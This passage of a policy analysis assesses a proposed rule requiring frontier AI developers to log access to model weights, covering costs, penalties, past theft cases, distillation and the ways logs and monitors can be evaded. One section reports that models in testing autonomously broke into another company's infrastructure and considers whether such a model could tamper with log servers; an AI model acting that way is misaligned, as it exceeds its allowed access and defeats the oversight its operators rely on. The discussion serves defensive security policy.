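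| Time allowed | What the developer must have done |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Listed its finished weights and begun logging access to the main stores |
| 9 months | Added checkpoints, compressed and fine-tuned copies, cloud hosts and AI agents, and begun sending codes to the regulator |
| 15 months | Added cluster, network and process records, with staff reviewing alerts day and night |
| 18 months, then every year | Passed the auditor's test reads and completed a practice handover |

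Three months should be enough for the first step because it asks for little more than RAND's lowest security level.

The rule also needs penalties. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is about a ninth of the estimated yearly cost of the full system, so a developer could save money by paying the fine instead of complying. Fines should grow with each month of delay until they exceed those savings. Deliberately deleting or altering records should carry much larger fines. A developer that finds a gap itself, reports it and fixes it promptly should not be fined, because that would discourage developers from looking for gaps.

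### Whether such a rule would work

Supporters can point to several advantages over the federal mandates, including the small number of companies involved. GAO's audit covered 23 agencies with very different systems, while a weight-access rule might begin with five developers, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. However, large departments did badly under M-21-31 partly because they had so many systems, and a developer with several cloud hosts and hundreds of thousands of machines may have the same difficulty. The advantage will also shrink as more companies train models above the threshold.

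The rule would also protect only one kind of asset, whereas OMB had to cover everything from mainframes to spam filters. RAND observes in a later report that a company can centralise model weights on secured servers, while algorithmic insights are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But developers have not necessarily centralised their weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that training a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, and describes a dedicated team that monitors how each person uses that access. A developer that followed this advice would have fewer accesses to explain, which would make the logging rule easier to meet.

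Frontier developers should find it easier than agencies did to pay for logging. A yearly cost of $9.3 million is less than 2 percent of revenue even for a company at the $500 million threshold, and such a company would probably have fewer than 100,000 machines. But experienced analysts are scarce, and the engineers who would build the logging system are the same people the company wants working on its next model.

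The objections are mostly about how AI research is done. Researchers change their programs constantly, and a logging system that depends on each program to report its own reads would soon break. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and let researchers try out new code elsewhere on the protected network. That ban would be a heavy burden, and logging doesn't require it. A developer could instead encrypt every covered copy and have one service hand out the keys. Any program would need a key from that service to read the weights, and the service would log each request, so researchers could change their code as often as they liked. But if the service failed, training could stop, and engineers would be tempted to build a way around it.

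A second objection is that developers cannot log access to copies they do not know about. Lockwood says that AI clusters rely heavily on fast disks inside each machine instead of one shared file system. Copies of checkpoints may therefore be spread across thousands of disks. The EU code already calls for a registry of the places where weights are stored, but such a list is out of date as soon as someone makes another copy. The key service would also help here, because it would record each approved copy, and an unregistered encrypted copy would be unreadable without a key. It would not solve the problem of decrypted copies. Developers could search their disks for very large files, which are hard to hide, but they would probably never find every copy. This is the strongest objection and the main reason to score developers on a percentage that includes the copies they missed.

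The last objection is that companies would comply only on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0 percent for quantitative thresholds on containment. That framework promised security controls that would make stealing the weights "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, a standard no auditor could test. GAO's count of agencies' logging tiers also relied largely on interviews and documents. Test reads are the best answer, since a company cannot pass them with a well-written policy. But someone independent has to carry them out, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of the bodies needed to assess developers do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, which would help once there are enough auditors.

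Some experts would rather spend the effort on preventing theft. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to bring American AI systems up to RAND's highest security level. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029, and covers secure buildings and specialised chips that companies must plan years ahead. Its list of controls has no section on audit logs because this first version deals only with measures that need a long lead time. A developer could, by contrast, start logging access to its main weight stores within months. The key service and second approvals that make the logs useful would also be a step towards the higher level.

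## Which thefts of weights the logs would not show

Someone could steal a frontier developer's weights and leave only records that look normal, or no record at all, even if the developer complied with every part of such a mandate. This is true even if it logged each access to every covered copy it knew of, kept the records for years and had analysts on duty day and night.

How much this matters depends on what the log is for. A developer can use it to stop a theft in progress, to notice one afterwards, or to prove what the thief took. The developer would have very little time to stop a theft. At 10 gigabits per second, a 4-terabyte model takes about 53 minutes to copy, and a version compressed to 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes. The State Department, which did unusually well against the 2023 email theft, still needed about two days to notice it.

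A theft can be noticed later, but only if something about the access looks odd. It can be proved years later, even if the access looked normal at the time, provided that the record survives and investigators have some reason to open it. Most of the thefts described below defeat the first two uses of logs, and some defeat the third as well.

### Known cases at AI developers

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google. Ding was an engineer who worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so his job gave him access to the files he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google logged employees' file transfers, and software and analysts checked its access data for malicious activity. The department's *Chinese National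 Residing in California Arrested for Theft* explains that his way of copying the files got past Google's data loss prevention system.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 files he had uploaded earlier. Google searched his past activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The Wire China reports that Google had received a tip. Google found the earlier files on 29 December, 19 months after the first upload, when Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

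The logs were good evidence of what Ding had uploaded, and the FBI later found the files in his account. The logs were less useful for showing why he did it. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

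On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Camera footage showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting communications, and the case is still before the courts. They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

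Alfozan's lawyer disputes the wider accusations. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), he wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a magistrate released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors want revoked. Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

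Neither case involved weights, as far as the public record shows, but two others came closer. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had limited to about 40 organisations. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They used the model, but nothing published suggests that they copied its weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

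| Case | What was at stake | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Designs for chips and data-centre software | Google noticed a late upload, but found the main theft only after a tip |
| Meta, 2023 | Model weights | The files appeared in public |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg reported it |
| OpenAI, 2026 (allegations) | Conversations and confidential files | Staff found the recorder |

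The table is not a complete list, and it cannot include thefts that nobody has discovered. Logs contributed little to the discovery of the thefts it does list, though at Google they mattered a great deal once somebody knew where to look. These cases don't support a promise that a logging mandate will catch thieves in the act.

### Access that looks like ordinary work

An authorised engineer who steals weights may leave the same record as one doing the job properly, and so may an intruder using that engineer's account. Of all the ways around an access log, blending in with normal work has the most evidence behind it. The SolarWinds attackers worked largely with stolen credentials, and CISA's *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection* warns that attackers increasingly rely on tools already present on the systems they enter.

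The approval field in the sample record helps less here than against a crude intruder. If someone using the account requests a plausible evaluation job on 64 machines, a colleague will probably approve it, because colleagues approve such jobs every day. The log then contains a matching approval, so the software clears the load automatically.

Records of outbound traffic are more promising. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing privileged access to stored models with unusual spikes in the data leaving the network. This should work better for weights than it did for Ding's documents, because 4 terabytes are much harder to hide in a company's normal traffic than 500 files. Size also rules out some low-tech methods. Someone can photograph a confidential memo, but photographing a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 2 billion pictures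 at 1,000 numbers per picture.

Google also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But a colleague scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so the entry records placed him in his American office. Camera footage showed this, again only after the tip.

The main safeguard is to let fewer people and programs read the weights. Many researchers need to run a model, but a service can run it for them without giving them the file. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how fast data can leave the protected systems. These limits would slow down even a thief whose access looks legitimate, giving analysts days instead of minutes to notice the theft.

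### Twenty-five false alarms a day

Analysts have to find the rare theft among many honest accesses. The developer in the earlier estimate had 25,000 accesses a day, or about 9.1 million a year. Suppose one of those is a theft and triggers an alert, and the detection software also wrongly flags a small share of the honest accesses. The table gives the results. A quick review takes 15 minutes and a full one takes four hours. In a full review, the analyst speaks to the employee, checks the story with someone else and looks at past activity.

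| Share wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | False alerts a year | Chance that a given alert is the theft | Hours a day, quick reviews | Hours a day, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | About 9,100 | 1 in 9,100 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | About 910 | 1 in 910 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | About 90 | 1 in 90 | 0.1 | 1 |

Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an analyst who opened 25 alerts a day would expect to see only one real theft a year. The three analysts on duty have 72 hours of work a day between them, which is ample for 25 quick reviews but not enough for 25 full ones. Quick reviews may well be useless against an insider with a good explanation, since Google interviewed Ding and still missed 500 files.

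Hiring more people is therefore a poor first response. At a false-alert rate of 1 in 100,000, the same team gets one false alert every four days and has time to investigate each one properly, including searching the person's last two years of activity. Google did not take that last step until 29 December.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more thefts, as happens when the developer makes its software less sensitive. The developer could instead require two warning signs, such as an unusual load and an unusual outbound transfer. If each sign wrongly appeared in 1 in 1,000 honest accesses and the two were independent, both would appear in honest accesses only about nine times a year. But if each sign appeared in 80 percent of thefts, both would appear in only 64 percent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because moving a model to a new data centre produces both signs at once.

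The same arithmetic is a problem for any rule that counts alerts. An analyst who closes every alert unread as a false alarm will be right more than 99.98 percent of the time at the 1 in 1,000 rate. A regulator that rewarded prompt closure would give that analyst the top score. It would also have counted Google's alert of December 2023 as a success, because that alert was closed within six days with a signed statement. Rewarding a low number of false alarms would be no better, because the easiest way to reduce them is to switch off detection rules.

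Staged thefts are a fairer test. The auditor arranges suspicious accesses without telling the analysts, and records whether they escalate each one and how quickly. If a team catches 14 in a row, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 80 percent of thefts of that kind, because a team that catches 80 percent would catch 14 in a row less than 5 percent of the time (0.8 to the 14th power). The test reads proposed earlier check only whether the system records an access, so a developer could pass them even if nobody understood the log.

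### Copies outside the inventory

A developer can log access only to copies of the weights that it controls, unless it persuades the holders of other copies to log access too. Even a perfect record of Meta's Llama downloads would have shown only approved researchers receiving approved copies, because the leak happened afterwards, on somebody else's computer.

The Mythos case is a milder example. According to SC Media, Anthropic said that the incident stayed within a contractor's environment and affected none of its own systems. Much of the evidence was therefore probably in another company's logs. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 organisations probably had access to the model and that a leak was close to inevitable.

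Contracts can require partners to keep the same records as the developer, and auditors can check the larger partners. Neither helps with a forgotten checkpoint on a disk missing from every inventory. Bills for storage and network traffic might reveal such a copy, because somebody usually pays for the space. A developer could also give each partner a slightly different version of the weights, so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. This would only provide proof after a leak, and a careful thief might remove the differences.

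Keeping the weights is safer than sharing them with partners. Most partners want to use a model, which they can do through servers that the developer controls. If a partner must hold a copy, the developer's key service can keep stray encrypted files unreadable, but the partner's machines still have to decrypt the weights to run them.

### Copying below the level of the software

That last problem exists on the developer's own machines too. A computer normally needs the decrypted weights in its memory to run the model. The access log will contain an entry for loading them, with an approval and a job number, and then nothing more while the model runs. Someone who reads the weights directly from the memory or the hardware may bypass the programs that write the log.

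There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen model weights in this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft would leave few traces and the victim might never learn of it. It probably takes more skill, money or physical access than using a stolen account, so most thieves would have little reason to try it while easier methods still work. If developers block those methods, more thieves may try it.

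Useful records in this case are mostly about objects and people, such as who entered the machine room, which parts a technician replaced, and whether the serial numbers of retired disks match those of the disks destroyed. Physical inspection also matters. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room about two days after somebody installed it, and no login record would have shown it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that itself protects weights, partly for settings where the secure areas built into today's chips are not strong enough, such as highly sensitive national security work. The agenda also calls protecting weights against the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. A logging mandate could start years before such hardware is common, so a drafter should not delay the mandate until the hardware is ready.

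### When the log itself is wrong

An intruder who controls the logging system can prevent it from recording a theft, and the hourly codes would not reveal the omission. They also would not reveal a record that was misleading from the start, like Ding's badge entries. The door system correctly recorded that his badge opened the door, and nobody altered the entries, so a tamper-proof log would have contained the same misleading entries.

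No intruder in the federal cases is known to have altered the logs, but the SolarWinds attackers got in through Orion, a monitoring product with broad privileges. Attackers could compromise a logging system for weights in the same way. It would need fewer privileges than Orion, but it would still run close to the company's most valuable files.

The intruder may also be an AI system. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The incident shows that a model in testing can break into another company's infrastructure, though not that the models tampered with any logs. It would therefore be unwise to assume that such a model could not reach a log server on the developer's own network.

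The best check is a second record that different people keep on different equipment. The key service records how many keys it issued, the storage system records how much data it sent, and a cloud host has its own network records. If the key service issued 20,000 keys in a day and the storage system sent enough data for 20,100 loads, somebody has to explain the other 100. This works only if no single administrator or AI agent can change both records. Separation of duties is therefore the main safeguard, and comparing the records is a way to find out when it has failed.

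### Thefts before the first record and after the last

Logs don't record what happened before logging began, as the Commerce Department found in 2023. If a developer started logging access to its main weight stores in 2027, those logs would not show a theft in 2026.

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way Microsoft could revoke its stolen signing key. The thief's copy keeps working, and the damage ends only when the model is so outdated that nobody wants it. The law can still preserve some evidence by forbidding developers, from the day it passes, to delete storage, network or billing records that bear on covered weights. Those records will be incomplete, but keeping what already exists is quick and does not depend on the technical rules.

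The logs may also expire before anyone looks for them. The table compares the retention periods in the two federal memoranda with several intrusions attributed to states and with Ding's theft. The last two columns show whether log entries from the first day of each incident would still have existed when the victim discovered it.

| Case | Entry | Discovery | Time hidden | 12 months (M-26-14) | 30 months (M-21-31) |
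|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds' customers | March 2020 | December 2020 | 9 months | Yes | Yes |
| SolarWinds itself | January or September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 or 23 months | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's network, a possible source of the stolen key | April 2021 | June 2023 | 26 months | No | Yes |
| Ding at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months | No | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | Unknown | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | No | No |

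Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that broke into American infrastructure operators. CISA and partner agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. These figures all cover only intrusions that someone discovered, so they probably understate how long the best attackers stay hidden.

If Google had kept only one year of logs, it would have lost its records of the first seven months of Ding's uploads, including the theft of design specifications that the indictment dates to about 1 June 2022. The remaining entries would all have been more than six months old, so M-26-14's minimum would have allowed them to be in an archive that investigators first had to restore.

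The retention rule proposed earlier does better, but it still has a gap. It requires records to be kept until at least two years after a model stops being covered. If a model stays covered for 18 months, the record of a theft on its first day must be kept for 42 months, and the record of one on its last day for 24. A group that stayed hidden for five years could be discovered after both records had been deleted. Ten years of access records would cost less than $4 a month to store at the price assumed earlier, so a drafter could make ten years the minimum.

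The network records are harder to keep, because at 10 terabytes a day nobody will want to store them for ten years. After 30 months, an investigator might know that an account had read the whole model but not whether the data left the building. A partial solution is to delete the detailed records but keep a daily total of the outbound data from each machine. For 100,000 machines at 100 bytes each, the totals would take up 10 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes over ten years. They would not show where the data went, but an investigator could start with any machine that had sent out an unexplained 4 terabytes in a particular week.

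### Imitation through the public interface

A competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities without accessing its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The original model runs on weights that an approved job loaded, so the access log shows nothing unusual. The weight-access rule proposed above excludes prompts, so it cannot detect distillation.

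There is much more evidence of distillation than of stolen weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that it had happened to them, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and dates the activity to at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

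Whether this is theft is disputed. CyberScoop notes that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate purposes, and that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work. The agencies acknowledge the legitimate uses but object to the scale and the concealment. Distillation also gives the imitator less than the weights would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that imitators get similar, cheaper models without the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

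Records of customers' accounts and queries can reveal distillation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests looking at the volume and timing of queries and at signs of systematic probing. An analyst may learn very little from one account. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen customer could easily reach in a few months. The pattern appears only when someone connects many accounts, and the companies in the advisory also spread their requests over several developers and resellers. Some imitators may also buy real customers' conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct querying, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

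Better checks on who opens accounts, limits on use, and cooperation between developers are more suitable safeguards against distillation than a weight log. ASIS International reports that the White House plans to share information about foreign campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate. If Congress wants records of distillation, it should require them in a separate rule, because those records contain customers' private conversations and need different limits on who may read them.

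The access log can still help when a foreign company releases a model that closely resembles an American one and the American developer has to work out whether the company imitated its model or stole it. If every recorded read of the weights has an explanation that holds up when checked, imitation becomes more likely than theft. If 4 terabytes went somewhere that nobody can account for, theft becomes a serious possibility, and the developer knows which week to investigate.
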